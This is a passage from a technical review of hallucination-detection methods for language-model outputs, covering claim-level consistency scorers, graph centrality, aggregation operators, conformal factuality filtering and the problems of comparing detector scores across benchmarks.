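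The second figure is hard to reconcile with the average of 0.79 that Farquhar and colleagues measured, also on instruction-tuned models. One possible reason is that Huang and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.7 and Farquhar and colleagues at 1. A lower temperature makes sampling less random, so the answers vary less. The models and questions also differed. The high-confidence errors can't explain the whole gap, because they made up only about 5 to 16 percent of the tuned models' errors.

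Disagreement between sampled answers can also mislead. In an example from Farquhar and colleagues, the question was when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Some sampled answers gave 1998 and others 1 October 1998. The method put them in different groups and flagged the answer as a likely confabulation, although both dates were right.

Samples from a different model could help detect errors that the first model repeats. Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6 percent of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. Tan and colleagues used this finding to build a probe that takes a second model's activations as input. The four families of scorers below all use samples from a single model, so they all have trouble with repeated errors.

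### Comparing a unit with whole responses

The simplest consistency-based scorer checks each unit against the full text of every sampled response. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *LUQ*, developed a method of this kind because older methods, which compared whole answers with each other, found nearly all pairs of long answers similar. Their method works as follows:

1. Generate an original response and m sampled responses to the same prompt.
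2. Split the original response into sentences.
3. Give an entailment model each sampled response as the premise and each sentence as the hypothesis.
4. Average the results for each sentence over the sampled responses.

In the notation of Bouchard and colleagues, the score of a unit s is

c(s) = (1/m) Σⱼ η(yⱼ, s),

where yⱼ is the j-th sampled response and η is an agreement measure, a function that returns a number between 0 and 1 for how well two texts agree. LUQ uses sentences as units. A variant called LUQ-Atomic uses claims, which ChatGPT extracts.

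At this step LUQ is very close to SelfCheckGPT, whose risk score for a sentence is one minus the same average. Unlike SelfCheckGPT, LUQ then repeats the calculation with each response in turn as the original and averages the results into one uncertainty value for the prompt. Zhang and colleagues found correlations between this value and factuality ranging from −0.60 for GPT-4 to −0.85 for Gemini 1.0 Pro. These correlations measure how well LUQ identifies difficult prompts, not how well it finds the false sentence in a response. Bouchard and colleagues tested the latter when they used the same formula as a unit scorer.

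### Measuring agreement

The choice of η can matter as much as the choice of family. Let p_e be the probability of entailment and p_c the probability of contradiction. The table applies the three entailment measures to a sampled response that supports a claim, one that doesn't mention it, and one that contradicts it. The probabilities are invented but typical.

| Sampled response | p_e | Neutral | p_c | Entailment: p_e | Non-contradiction: 1 − p_c | Neutral removed: p_e/(p_e + p_c) |
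|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supports the claim | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Doesn't mention it | 0.04 | 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| Contradicts it | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.80 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.02 |

The measures give similar scores to responses that support or contradict a claim, but different scores to responses that don't mention it, so they can rank two claims in opposite orders. Suppose two of ten sampled responses support claim A and the other eight don't mention it, while six support claim B and four contradict it. Entailment gives A 0.21 and B 0.55, so A looks riskier. Non-contradiction gives A 0.99 and B 0.67, and removing the neutral class gives A 0.84 and B 0.60, so B looks riskier on both.

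Which order is better depends on why the other sampled responses omit A. If A is a true but minor detail, most responses will leave it out, and entailment penalises it unfairly. If the model invented A, the other responses will also leave it out, and non-contradiction fails to penalise it. Zhang and colleagues drop the neutral class on the grounds that neutral sentences generally don't affect the factuality of a response. Bouchard and colleagues found that plain entailment ranked claims better than either alternative, which suggests that claims missing from the other responses are often wrong, at least in answers of about 100 words on a single subject.

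Removing the neutral class also makes the score unstable when a response doesn't mention the claim, because p_e and p_c are then both close to 0 and their ratio depends on tiny differences. If the entailment model had returned 0.01 for entailment and 0.04 for contradiction in the middle row, the score would have been 0.20 instead of 0.80, even though the probability of "neutral" would still have been 95 percent.

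Other measures compare texts without an entailment model. Bouchard and Chauhan (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models*, describe three that also appear in the later work on long answers:

- Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between the embeddings of two texts. It ranges from −1 to 1, so (cos + 1)/2 brings it into the range from 0 to 1.
- BERTScore works on tokens. It matches each token in one text with the most similar token in the other and averages the similarities. Doing this in both directions gives a precision and a recall, which it combines into an F1 score.
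- Exact match is 1 if the two texts are identical and 0 otherwise. It suits short answers with only one possible wording.

Embedding similarity is a weak test of truth because it mostly reflects what a text is about. "Marie Curie died in Paris" and "Marie Curie died in Passy" share their subject and nearly all their words, so they have similar embeddings, but they can't both be true. Cosine similarity and BERTScore's F1 are also symmetric, but entailment isn't. "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867" entails "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw", but not the reverse.

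These measures are also suited only to texts of similar length. A single claim and a whole biography have different embeddings even if the biography contains the claim. Bouchard and colleagues therefore use only the entailment measures to compare units with whole responses. They add the other measures when they compare units with units or answers with answers.

Researchers must also choose an entailment model. Zhang and colleagues used DeBERTa-v3-large, trained on a dataset that suits long premises and short hypotheses, while Bouchard and colleagues used an older DeBERTa model. Farquhar and colleagues used GPT-3.5 for sentence-length answers and DeBERTa for claims from biographies. Two papers that report "entailment" results may therefore use different models as well as different formulas.

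### Comparing a unit with its best match

Entailment models can be less reliable with long premises. LUQ-Pair, another variant by Zhang and colleagues, avoids them by splitting the sampled responses too. It compares each original sentence with every sentence of a sampled response and keeps only the highest score. The general formula is

c(s) = (1/m) Σⱼ max η(s′, s),

where the maximum runs over all units s′ in the sampled response yⱼ. Zhang and colleagues found that LUQ-Pair and LUQ-Atomic both consistently did better than LUQ.

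Matching can miss support that is spread over several sentences. Suppose a sampled response contains the sentences "Marie Curie entered a sanatorium in Passy in 1934. She died there that July." Together they entail that she died in Passy, but neither does alone. A comparison with the whole response could detect this support, while the best match would probably get a low score.

The maximum also works badly with some agreement measures. With entailment, it picks the sentence that best supports the unit, but with non-contradiction it picks the sentence that contradicts the unit least, which can be almost any sentence on another aspect of the subject. For example, a sampled response that puts Curie's death in Passy may also mention her Nobel Prizes. The sentence about the prizes doesn't contradict "Marie Curie died in Paris", so the false claim scores close to 1. This probably explains why matched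 non-contradiction had an AUROC of only 0.48 to 0.50 for the five models that Bouchard and colleagues tested on science and geography questions. Because the matching rule and the agreement measure interact, a poor result for one pairing is weak evidence about either component alone.

### Turning a unit into a question

Farquhar and colleagues considered scoring long answers by regenerating each sentence and comparing the versions. But a model that first wrote about a person's family might write about their career the next time. The versions would then differ because the model had changed the subject, even if it was certain of every fact. The long-form version of semantic entropy keeps the subject fixed by asking questions:

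1. Split the response into factoids.
2. Have a language model write six questions to which the factoid could be the answer.
3. Give each question to the original model, together with the text that precedes the factoid, and collect three short answers.
4. Group these answers and the original factoid by meaning, and compute the entropy of the groups.
5. Average the entropies over the six questions.

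For Q questions with k new answers each, the average entropy is

U(s) = −(1/Q) Σ_q Σ_g P(g) log P(g),

where P(g) is the share of the k + 1 answers to question q that fall into group g. This counts answers and needs no token probabilities. Bouchard and Chauhan turn entropy into a confidence score by dividing it by its largest possible value and subtracting the result from 1. Here that gives c(s) = 1 − U(s)/log(k + 1).

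With three new answers and the original factoid, a question has five possible scores. If all four agree, the score is 1. A split of three to one gives 0.59, two pairs give 0.50, one pair and two single answers give 0.25, and four different answers give 0. The score depends only on the sizes of the groups. If the factoid says Curie died in Paris and all three new answers say Passy, the score is 0.59. It is also 0.59 if two new answers agree with the factoid and one says Passy, although the factoid has much more support in this case.

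Bouchard and colleagues generalise the method so that it works with other agreement measures. They collect a first answer a₀ and k further answers to the question and compute

c(s) = (1/k) Σⱼ η(a₀, aⱼ).

This version leaves out the original unit and compares only the new answers with each other. If the model answers "Passy" every time, the false claim that Curie died in Paris gets a score of 1. Farquhar and colleagues included the original unit in the comparison partly to keep the score tied to it. The two versions can therefore give different results for the same questions and answers, so an experiment on one doesn't directly test the other.

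According to Farquhar and colleagues, question writing is the main source of errors in this family. It becomes harder as claims get narrower. Katherine Ryan, from the earlier example, had five professions, so the model might answer a question about her profession with "comedian", "writer" and "presenter". All three are correct, but they and the original claim that she was an actor form four groups, so a true claim gets the lowest possible score. The question "Who worked as an actor?" is even worse, since thousands of names would be correct.

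A more specific question, such as "What was Katherine Ryan's relation to the profession of acting?", suggests the answer, so consistent replies from the model are weak evidence that the claim is true.

Claims that make no sense by themselves also cause trouble, but they seem rarer. When Bouchard and colleagues checked 410 extracted claims by hand, only 13 needed the surrounding text, so narrowness is the more likely reason their question-based scorers did poorly on claims. Farquhar and colleagues' factoids often combine several facts, which makes it easier to write a question with one complete answer.

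### Placing claims in a graph

The scorers described so far treat each claim separately. Jiang, Ruan and colleagues (2024), in *Graph-based Uncertainty Metrics for Long-form Language Model Outputs*, also use the links between claims that appear in the same responses. They build a graph in three steps:

1. Generate one response at temperature 0 and several more at temperature 1.
2. Split five of the responses into claims and merge the lists. A language model adds a claim to the combined list only if no claim already there entails it.
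3. Draw a line, called an edge, between a response and a claim if the response entails the claim.

The graph is bipartite, meaning edges run only between responses and claims. Each claim's score is its centrality, a measure of how well connected it is. The table gives the main formulas for a graph with m responses and U distinct claims, where dist(s, v) is the number of edges on the shortest path from claim s to another node v. Bouchard and colleagues added the harmonic and Laplacian measures.

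| Centrality | Formula for claim s | A claim scores high if |
|---|---|---|
| Degree | (edges of s)/m | many responses entail it |
| Closeness | (m + 2(U − 1))/Σ dist(s, v) | it has short paths to all other nodes |
| Harmonic | (1/H) Σ 1/dist(s, v), with H = m + (U − 1)/2 | it has many nodes nearby |
| Betweenness | (1/B) Σ (share of shortest paths between u and v that pass through s), with B the largest possible sum | it connects other nodes |
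| PageRank | (1 − d)/(m + U) + d Σ PR(v)/(edges of v), over the neighbours v of s | a random walk along the edges visits it often |
| Laplacian | (L(G) − L(G without s))/L(G), with L the sum of squared eigenvalues of the graph's Laplacian matrix | removing it changes the graph a lot |

Degree centrality is the same as comparing a claim with whole responses. A claim has one edge for each response that entails it, so its number of edges divided by m is

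(1/m) Σⱼ 1[yⱼ entails s],

where the bracket is 1 if the response entails the claim and 0 otherwise. This is the unit-response formula with a yes-or-no entailment verdict as η. Weighting each edge by its entailment probability gives the version with p_e. The graph of Jiang and colleagues also includes the original response, which entails all its own claims. If k of the m sampled responses entail one of these claims, its score changes from k/m to (k + 1)/(m + 1), which leaves the ranking of the original response's claims unchanged. Degree centrality therefore doesn't justify the work of building a graph.

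Closeness does use the rest of the graph. In an example with four responses and four claims, all four responses say that Marie Curie was born in Warsaw, and responses 1, 2 and 3 say that she won a Nobel Prize in chemistry. Only response 1 says that she died in Passy, and only response 4 says that she died in Paris.

| Claim | Responses that entail it | Degree | Sum of distances | Closeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
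| Born in Warsaw | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1.00 | 10 | 1.00 |
| Nobel Prize in chemistry | 1, 2, 3 | 0.75 | 14 | 0.71 |
| Died in Passy | 1 | 0.25 | 18 | 0.56 |
| Died in Paris | 4 | 0.25 | 20 | 0.50 |

The two claims about her death have the same degree. But "died in Passy" is two steps from the widely shared claim about the chemistry prize, because response 1 contains both, while "died in Paris" is four steps from it. Closeness therefore gives more weight to a claim when the other claims in its response have support. This helps if errors tend to occur together in the same response, but hurts if an otherwise typical response contains one invented claim.

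Jiang and colleagues found that false claims were on average farther from other claims than true ones were. Closeness had a higher AUROC than degree in all 12 combinations of dataset, model and number of responses, by 0.016 to 0.057. Part of this gain may come from breaking ties, since tied pairs count as half in AUROC. With five responses and yes-or-no verdicts, degree can take only five values for claims that at least one response entails. Entailment probabilities also break ties, which may be why Bouchard and colleagues found claim-response entailment about as accurate as the best graph scores.

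A centrality score between 0 and 1 may not be usable as a probability. PageRank values add up to 1 over the whole graph, so the average in a graph with 85 nodes is about 0.01, even if most claims are true. In Bouchard and colleagues' biography experiments, PageRank had an expected calibration error of 0.63 to 0.78, compared with 0.09 to 0.21 for closeness. PageRank can still rank claims well, but a threshold such as 0.5 would flag nearly all of them.

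### What each family costs

Scoring involves comparing texts, usually with a small entailment model, and generating extra text with a large language model. Bouchard and colleagues give formulas for both. The table shows the results for a response with N = 25 claims, m = 10 sampled responses and, for question answering, Q = 1 question per claim with k = 5 sampled answers. The graph has U distinct claims, about three times as many as the original response, because the sampled responses add new ones.

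| Scorer | Comparisons | In this example | Extra generations | In this example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim against whole responses | mN | 250 | m + 1 | 11 |
| Graph | mU | 750 | 3m + 1 | 31 |
| Claim against best match | mN² | 6,250 | 2m + 1 | 21 |
| Question answering | kQN | 125 | ((k + 1)Q + 1)N + 1 | 176 |

Comparing claims with whole responses takes 11 generations, ten for the samples and one to extract the claims. Scoring with the graph takes 20 more, to extract claims from each sample and merge them into the combined list. The merging steps have to run one after another, so extra hardware can't speed them up much. The best-match scorer, which Bouchard and colleagues didn't run on claims, would take 21 generations, ten for the samples and 11 to extract claims.

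Question answering needs the fewest comparisons and by far the most generations. For each of the 25 claims, a model writes one question and gives one initial and five sampled answers, which makes 175 generations, plus one to extract the claims. Bouchard and colleagues list about 250 comparisons for this scorer in their summary of computing requirements, but their formula gives 125 with five sampled answers. The original settings of Farquhar and colleagues require even more generations. They use two prompts to write six questions per claim and generate three answers to each question, which makes 20 generations per claim, or about 500 for 25 claims.

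Counting generations somewhat overstates the difference, because an answer to one of these questions may be only a few words long, while sampled responses in these experiments averaged about 80 to 155 words. But each call still has to process its prompt, and some providers limit the number of calls.

Each comparison takes less computation, but the total can still be large. Bouchard and colleagues needed about 2.5 hours for each model and dataset to run 250 comparisons per prompt on a single NVIDIA T4, a modest graphics processor. At that rate, matching every claim with every other would take more than 60 hours. The number of comparisons for this matching also grows with the square of the number of claims, so doubling the length of both the response and the samples quadruples it.

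These estimates assume a small entailment model. Jiang and colleagues instead used the large language model that generated the responses to check which claims each response entails. If each check took a separate call, the graph's 750 comparisons would require 750 more generations, and the graph would take more compute than question answering.

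## Combining unit scores into one score for the response

Someone who has to accept or reject a whole answer needs a single score. Aggregation, the last of a detector's three steps, computes it from the unit scores. Each aggregation formula reflects a different assumption about how much harm one error does.

### The aggregation operators

Let c₁, …, cₙ be the unit scores of a response. Bouchard and colleagues mainly use the mean, but also test the minimum, the geometric mean and a rank-weighted mean. Other researchers use the product.

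- The mean, (c₁ + … + cₙ)/n, treats harm as proportional to the share of wrong claims. High scores can make up for a low one.
- The minimum treats a response as only as good as its worst claim. A second error costs nothing extra.
- The product, c₁ × … × cₙ, is the probability that every claim is true, provided that the scores are calibrated and the errors are independent. One error spoils the response.
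- The geometric mean is the nth root of the product. A low score pulls it down further than it pulls the mean, but high scores still compensate, unless one score is 0, which makes the result 0.
- A rank-weighted mean sorts the scores and gives the lowest ones the most weight. Equal weights turn it into the mean, and putting all the weight on the lowest score turns it into the minimum.

Suppose a detector scores the six claims about Marie Curie 0.95, 0.90, 0.95, 0.85, 0.40 and 0.80. The 0.40 is for the false claim that she died in Paris. Another response also has six claims, each scored 0.70.

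| Operator | Curie response | Six claims at 0.70 | Ranked higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.81 | 0.70 | Curie response |
| Geometric mean | 0.78 | 0.70 | Curie response |
| Rank-weighted mean, weights 6:5:4:3:2:1 | 0.73 | 0.70 | Curie response |
| Product | 0.22 | 0.12 | Curie response |
| Rank-weighted mean, each weight half the previous one | 0.62 | 0.70 | Six claims at 0.70 |
| Minimum | 0.40 | 0.70 | Six claims at 0.70 |

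The mean and the minimum put the same two responses in opposite orders, and a rank-weighted mean can give either order, depending on its weights.

Unit scores don't contain enough information to determine the probability that a response is free of errors. *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (King, Fatahi Bayat et al., 2026) points out that the minimum score is an upper bound on the probability that all claims are true, while the product of the scores is that probability if the claims are independent. The Curie response is more likely to be error-free if errors are independent (0.22 against 0.12), but less likely if errors coincide as often as the scores allow (0.40 against 0.70). Real errors tend to cluster, so the true probability usually lies between these two cases.

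### The best operator depends on the label

King and colleagues study AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps. They split the claim that an agent completed its task into conditions that must all hold, and have a language model score each condition. They then apply eight aggregation rules to the same scores, which isolates the effect of the rule. On 192 runs of office tasks, the product gave the most realistic probabilities, with an expected calibration error of 0.13, compared with 0.28 for the minimum and 0.51 for the mean. But it ranked the runs slightly worse, with an AUROC of 0.67, compared with 0.72 for the minimum and 0.71 for the mean. On a set of coding tasks, no rule had an AUROC above 0.57, so changing the rule couldn't make up for weak condition scores.

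The product is well calibrated partly because a task counts as completed only if every condition holds, and the product estimates the probability of that. Bouchard and colleagues instead test response scores against the share of correct claims. On that test, the mean did best overall and the minimum did notably worse. The test favours the mean because the share of correct claims is itself an average. They still suggest the minimum for high-risk uses, where missing one unsupported claim matters more than misjudging average accuracy.

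### HallDetect's hard rule

Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar (2026), in *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection*, combine a geometric mean with a rule that lets one bad claim condemn the response. Their detector, HallDetect, compares each claim with up to 31 overlapping chunks of a source document. The score of claim i is

dᵢ = max P(chunk entails claim i) − max P(chunk contradicts claim i),

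where each maximum runs over all the chunks. It ranges from −1 to 1, unlike the unit scores used so far. The score of the response is

FED = 1 − (d₁ × … × dₙ)^(1/n) if every dᵢ is above 0, and FED = 1 otherwise.

A higher FED means that the response is more likely to be hallucinated, and HallDetect flags responses at 0.5 or above.

The hard rule is meant to catch claims that the source confidently contradicts, but weak evidence can also trigger it. In a worked example, a summary of a city's transit plan adds that the new stations will have underground parking, which the source never mentions. The highest entailment probability is 0.06 and the highest contradiction probability is 0.21, so the claim scores −0.15, which alone would set FED to 1.

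The rule also makes FED jump when a claim's score drops to exactly 0. If nine claims score 0.95 and a tenth scores 0.01, FED is 0.40 and the response passes. If the tenth scores 0, FED is 1. On news summaries, HallDetect found 96 to 100 percent of the hallucinated responses, but only 58 to 64 percent of the responses it flagged were hallucinated. Oukelmoun and colleagues attribute this pattern to the aggregation. Their explanation is consistent with the formula, but confirming it would require testing another operator on the same claim scores.

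### The effect of length

The number of units changes the score that some operators give, even when the quality of the text stays the same. The table shows two artificial cases, each with 5 and 25 units. In the first, unit scores are drawn independently and uniformly from between 0.6 and 1, and the table gives the average result. In the second, one unit scores 0.1 and the rest score 0.9. The rank-weighted mean uses weights that fall in equal steps.

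| Operator | Even spread, 5 units | Even spread, 25 units | One low score, 5 units | One low score, 25 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.87 |
| Geometric mean | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| Rank-weighted mean | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.84 |
| Minimum | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Product | 0.33 | 0.004 | 0.07 | 0.008 |

The mean and geometric mean hardly change with length when unit scores are even, but they dilute a single error in a long response. The minimum reflects the error at any length, but it tends to fall as responses get longer because more units make a low score more likely. The product shrinks so much with length that a threshold that works for short answers will reject nearly every long one.

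These numbers match the experiments of Bouchard and colleagues, where each response had roughly five sentences or 25 claims. Switching from sentences to claims can therefore change the minimum or product of the unit scores considerably, even though the response is the same.

The product can also hide overconfidence in each claim. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the example of an incorrect ten-step answer in which the model is 80 percent confident of every step. The product is 11 percent, which is sensible for a wrong answer even though the confidence in each step is too high. Good calibration at the response level is therefore no evidence of good calibration at the claim level.

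With HallDetect's hard rule, the chance of a false alarm also depends on response length. If each true claim has a 5 percent chance of scoring 0 or less, and these mistakes are independent, a response with ten true claims has a 40 percent chance of a false alarm. HallDetect extracts at most ten claims, which limits this problem but leaves parts of longer responses unchecked.

An average over the whole response can hide a short error, while the least probable token may just be a rare name. *Lowest Span Confidence* (Qiao, Pan and colleagues, 2026) offers a compromise, which is to average the token probabilities over each pair of neighbouring words and keep the lowest average. On Llama-2-7B's answers to SQuAD, a reading comprehension dataset, the AUROC was 0.39 for the whole-response average, 0.75 for the lowest token and 0.84 for the lowest pair. On Natural Questions, a set of search queries,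 the figures were 0.74, 0.76 and 0.75. The same token probabilities can therefore look useless or useful depending on how they are combined, but the size of this effect varies between datasets.

### Averaging per response or pooling all claims

Researchers face a similar choice when they summarise results over a whole test set. Suppose one response has 10 claims, 5 of them correct, and another has 40 claims, 38 of them correct. Averaging per response gives (0.50 + 0.95)/2 = 0.73, while pooling the claims gives 43/50 = 0.86 because the longer response gets more weight. FActScore averages per response, so each prompt counts equally.

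Pooling claims across responses also changes what AUROC measures. Suppose a detector gives all ten claims in response A a score of 0.9 and all ten in response B a score of 0.3. Nine claims in A are correct, and two in B are. Within each response every pair is a tie, so AUROC is 0.5, no better than chance. Over the pooled claims, AUROC is 0.85, because most of the correct claims come from A and most of the false ones from B. A detector can therefore get a high pooled AUROC by recognising difficult prompts, even if it can't tell which claims in a response are false.

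### Filtering out doubtful claims

A system can also use the unit scores to edit the response. In uncertainty-aware decoding, which Jiang and colleagues proposed, the system drops every claim that scores below a threshold, and a language model writes a new response from the rest. The aggregate score is the mean score of the remaining claims. In the Curie example, a threshold of 0.5 removes the claim about her place of death and raises the mean from 0.81 to 0.89.

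The new score of 0.89 describes only the filtered text. The original response still says that Curie died in Paris, so showing it next to that score would mislead readers. Removing the lowest scores raises the mean even if the scores are random numbers, so only correctness labels can show whether the filter removed false claims.

The edited text can differ from the original in other ways:

- With graph-based scoring, the pool of claims includes those from the sampled responses, so the new response may contain statements that the original never made.
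- The model that rewrites the text can invent claims again, as *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) warns.
- Removing one step of an argument can leave later steps without support. *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026) notes that judging claims independently suits biographies but fails for reasoning.

Bouchard and colleagues add that filtered responses sound more confident, which could lead readers to trust the errors that remain. Their software therefore returns the filtered response together with the original and the score of every claim.

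Accuracy after filtering means little unless it is reported with the amount of content retained. If a filter reduces the Curie response to "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw", the filtered response has perfect accuracy. Bouchard and colleagues raised the accuracy of one model's biographies from 0.72 to about 0.90 by using a threshold at the 50th percentile, which discards about half of the claims.

A threshold tuned on one dataset may be of little use on another. Bouchard and colleagues chose thresholds that maximised F1, with correct claims as the positive class, for Llama 4 Maverick's responses. When they applied the entailment threshold from science and geography questions to biographies, F1 fell from 0.840 to 0.812. Accepting every biography claim would give about the same F1, because about 69 percent of the claims were correct. Moving a threshold between scorers can lower F1 more. For sentences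 in biographies, a threshold tuned on a question-based scorer cut the entailment scorer's F1 from 0.63 to 0.40.

### Thresholds with a statistical guarantee

Conformal factuality, which Mohri and Hashimoto introduced in 2024, chooses the threshold so that all the claims a response keeps are true with a probability of at least 1 − α. The user sets α, for example to 0.05. The method has four steps:

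1. Collect n calibration responses, split them into claims, and score and label every claim.
2. For each response, find the lowest threshold above which every claim is true. This is the score of its highest-scoring false claim, which is 0.40 in the Curie example.
3. Sort these n values from lowest to highest and take the one in position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up.
4. In new responses, keep only the claims that score above this value.

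The guarantee requires the calibration responses and the new response to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. The new response's unknown value from step 2 is then equally likely to fall in any of the n + 1 positions. With probability at least 1 − α, that value is no higher than the chosen threshold, in which case no false claim remains.

The threshold can be very strict. With 50 calibration responses and α = 0.05, the position is 49, so the second-highest value becomes the threshold. Just two calibration responses with high-scoring false claims will make the filter delete most true claims from every later response.

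The guarantee is also an average over prompts, so it can fail for a particular topic. Cherian and colleagues extended the method to subgroups of prompts, according to *Conformal Policy Control* (2026). The original method also counts a response as a failure if it keeps even one false claim. *IntroConformal* (2026), which deals with models that answer questions about images, instead limits the expected share of false claims among those kept. If one of twenty kept claims is false, the response is a failure under the original standard but has an error of only 0.05 when measured by the share of false claims. Both standards treat an empty response as free of error.

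Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-Based LLMs Robust?*, examine the effect of this last convention. They report the share of responses that keep at least one claim, the factuality of those responses alone, and power, the average share of true claims kept. When empty responses count as factual, a system could return nothing for 60 percent of prompts, include a false claim in one of every eight remaining responses, and still reach 95 percent factuality (0.60 + 0.40 × 0.875 = 0.95). Chen and colleagues also check whether the filtered text still contains enough correct information to answer the question.

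Their filtering tests cover biographies, mathematics problems and search queries. In every test, the model that writes the responses receives a reference text with the information it needs. At high factuality targets, every scoring method they compared on biographies kept few of the true claims.

They then broke the assumption of exchangeability in two ways. In one experiment, they calibrated the filter on claims from GPT-4 and applied it to responses from Qwen3-4B. Factuality could fall below the target, especially at high targets and on mathematics. With some entailment-based scorers, factuality still met the target, but the filter removed many true claims, and these scorers did worse when Llama-3.2-3B replaced Qwen3-4B. A guarantee obtained for one model may therefore not hold for its replacement.

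The other experiment replaced up to half of the claims in the test responses with plausible false ones. A language model wrote these and kept revising them until it judged that it could have produced them itself. Factuality fell sharply as the share of false claims grew. Adding the same share of false claims to the calibration data brought factuality back to the target but left far more responses empty. Adding too small a share left factuality below the target.

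These failures are consistent with the mathematics, since the experiments deliberately violated its assumption. The invented claims were also probably harder to detect than most real errors. But the people running a deployed system rarely know how its future errors will differ from those in its calibration data.

The guarantee also holds only if "true" means "labeled true". Chen and colleagues used GPT-5 nano to label the claims. On 200 claims from biographies, it agreed with one graduate student 76.5 percent of the time and with another 77 percent, while the students agreed with each other 73 percent of the time. Two careful people would therefore disagree on about one in four of the labels behind a guarantee that 95 percent of responses contain no false claim.

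## Why scores from different benchmarks cannot be compared

Published scores invite readers to rank detectors. Farquhar and colleagues measured an average AUROC of 0.79 for semantic entropy on short answers, and a probe called DRIFT later reached 0.91 on a benchmark called HaluBench, so DRIFT may look like the better detector. This conclusion depends on five premises:

1. Both scores concern the same target, meaning the same kind of error in the same unit of text.
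2. Both detectors scored the same examples.
3. The correctness labels are valid.
4. Neither detector had more resources or more careful tuning.
5. The difference is larger than chance would produce.

The first two premises fail as soon as the scores come from different benchmarks. The other three can fail even on a single benchmark.

### A score describes a detector and a benchmark together

Belikova and Rykov express the problem as a formula. The score of a detector d on a benchmark B is

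S(d; B) = mean of μ(ℓ̂, ℓ) over the examples in B, where ℓ̂ = Π(d(x, y, E)).

Each example consists of an input x, a response y, some evidence E and a label ℓ. The detector takes the first three and returns an output, such as scores for six claims. The conversion Π puts this output into the same form as the label, for instance by aggregating the scores and applying a threshold. The measure μ then compares the result with the label. The formula describes accuracy exactly, but it describes F1 and AUROC only roughly because they must be computed over the whole set of examples at once.

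The way claim scores are converted into a response score can decide whether a detector is marked right or wrong, even when its output stays the same. Suppose the detector flags anything below 0.5 in the earlier example of six claims about Marie Curie. On a benchmark that labels claims, it gets all six right, because it flags only the false claim about her place of death. On a benchmark that labels whole responses, the same six scores have to be combined into one. Using their mean of 0.81 wrongly lets the response pass, while using their minimum of 0.40 correctly flags it.

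According to Belikova and Rykov, scores from two benchmarks are directly comparable only if the meaning of the target, the unit, the set of labels, the conversion, the measure and the distribution of examples are all sufficiently compatible. They don't define "sufficiently", so readers know what to check but not how much a mismatch matters.

### Three ways in which benchmarks differ

The first of their three axes is provenance, or how the errors arose.

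- Natural errors occur when a model does its normal task, and annotators find them afterwards. RAGTruth is an example.
- Induced errors, which Belikova and Rykov call semi-natural, are also a model's own, but the researchers made them more likely. PsiloQA withholds the text that a model needs to answer the question. HaluEval-Wild selects real user queries that are likely to cause failures.
- Synthetic errors are ones that researchers put there. HADES alters existing text, and HaluEval has a language model write hallucinated answers on purpose.

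Natural errors are the most similar to those a deployed detector will encounter, but their number and kind vary between models and tasks. Synthetic errors let researchers choose how many errors of each kind to include, but a detector can learn to recognise the procedure that made them.

Second, benchmarks differ in typology, meaning the error types that their labels distinguish. HaluEval has only two labels, hallucinated or not. RAGTruth separates conflicts with the source from baseless additions, and divides each into evident and subtle cases. FaithBench, which covers summaries, has a separate label for benign hallucinations. With only two labels, a reader can't tell whether a detector missed contradictions or additions, even though the proportion of each in the benchmark affects the detector's score.

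A detector's recall can depend on the mix of errors in a benchmark. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan et al., 2026), one version of SelfCheckGPT caught 86.8 percent of the answers that contradicted their source, but only 59.3 percent of those that added something the source didn't mention. If these rates held elsewhere, its recall would be 81 percent on a benchmark where four in five errors were contradictions, and 65 percent on one where four in five were additions. The other five set-ups tested showed no significant difference between the two types, so a change in the mix could also change how the set-ups rank.

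The third axis is granularity, the unit that annotators label, which can be a response, a claim or a span (a marked stretch of text). Some benchmarks have labels for several of these units. Spans also vary in size. In an illustration by Belikova and Rykov, the same prediction scores from 0.27 to 1.00, depending on whether the annotation marks characters, words, entities or sentences and on the measure used with each.

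### Where a marked error begins and ends

People who agree that a sentence contains an error may still mark different parts of it. In the Curie response, one annotator might mark "Paris" and another "died in Paris". Belikova and Rykov studied such differences in the English test set of Mu-SHROOM, a benchmark that keeps every annotator's marks. Their 154 examples have 1,665 sets of marks, or about 11 per example. In 22.3 percent of the pairs of annotations that differed, one annotator's spans lay inside the other's.

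Most measures penalise such differences. Belikova and Rykov propose Span Coverage F1, which accepts them only when the predicted span lies entirely inside a reference span. Precision is the share of predicted spans that meet this condition, and recall is the share of reference spans that contain at least one predicted span. The score is the harmonic mean of the two.

Suppose the reference is "died in Paris" and a detector marks "Paris". Exact-match F1 is 0 because the boundaries differ. Character F1, which counts shared characters, is 0.56, because the detector found 5 of the 13 characters and marked no others. Span Coverage F1 is 1. If the detector marks "died in Paris" and the reference is "Paris", character F1 is still 0.56, but Span Coverage F1 falls to 0.

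In the experiment, Belikova and Rykov left out one annotator at a time and treated that person's marks as the prediction. They built two references from the other annotators' marks. The majority reference contains the characters that more than half of them marked, and the union reference contains every character that at least one of them marked. The table also gives scores for nested spans, partly overlapping spans, and an artificial test.

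| Measure | Majority reference | Union reference | Nested spans | Partial overlap | One character per span |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact-match F1 | 0.288 | 0.071 | 0.032 | 0.028 | 0.014 |
| Character F1 | 0.653 | 0.568 | 0.605 | 0.664 | 0.057 |
| Shared characters ÷ all marked characters | 0.561 | 0.462 | 0.503 | 0.551 | 0.031 |
| DetEval-1D | 0.574 | 0.239 | 0.281 | 0.406 | 0.014 |
| CLEval-1D | 0.626 | 0.559 | 0.605 | 0.650 | 0.057 |
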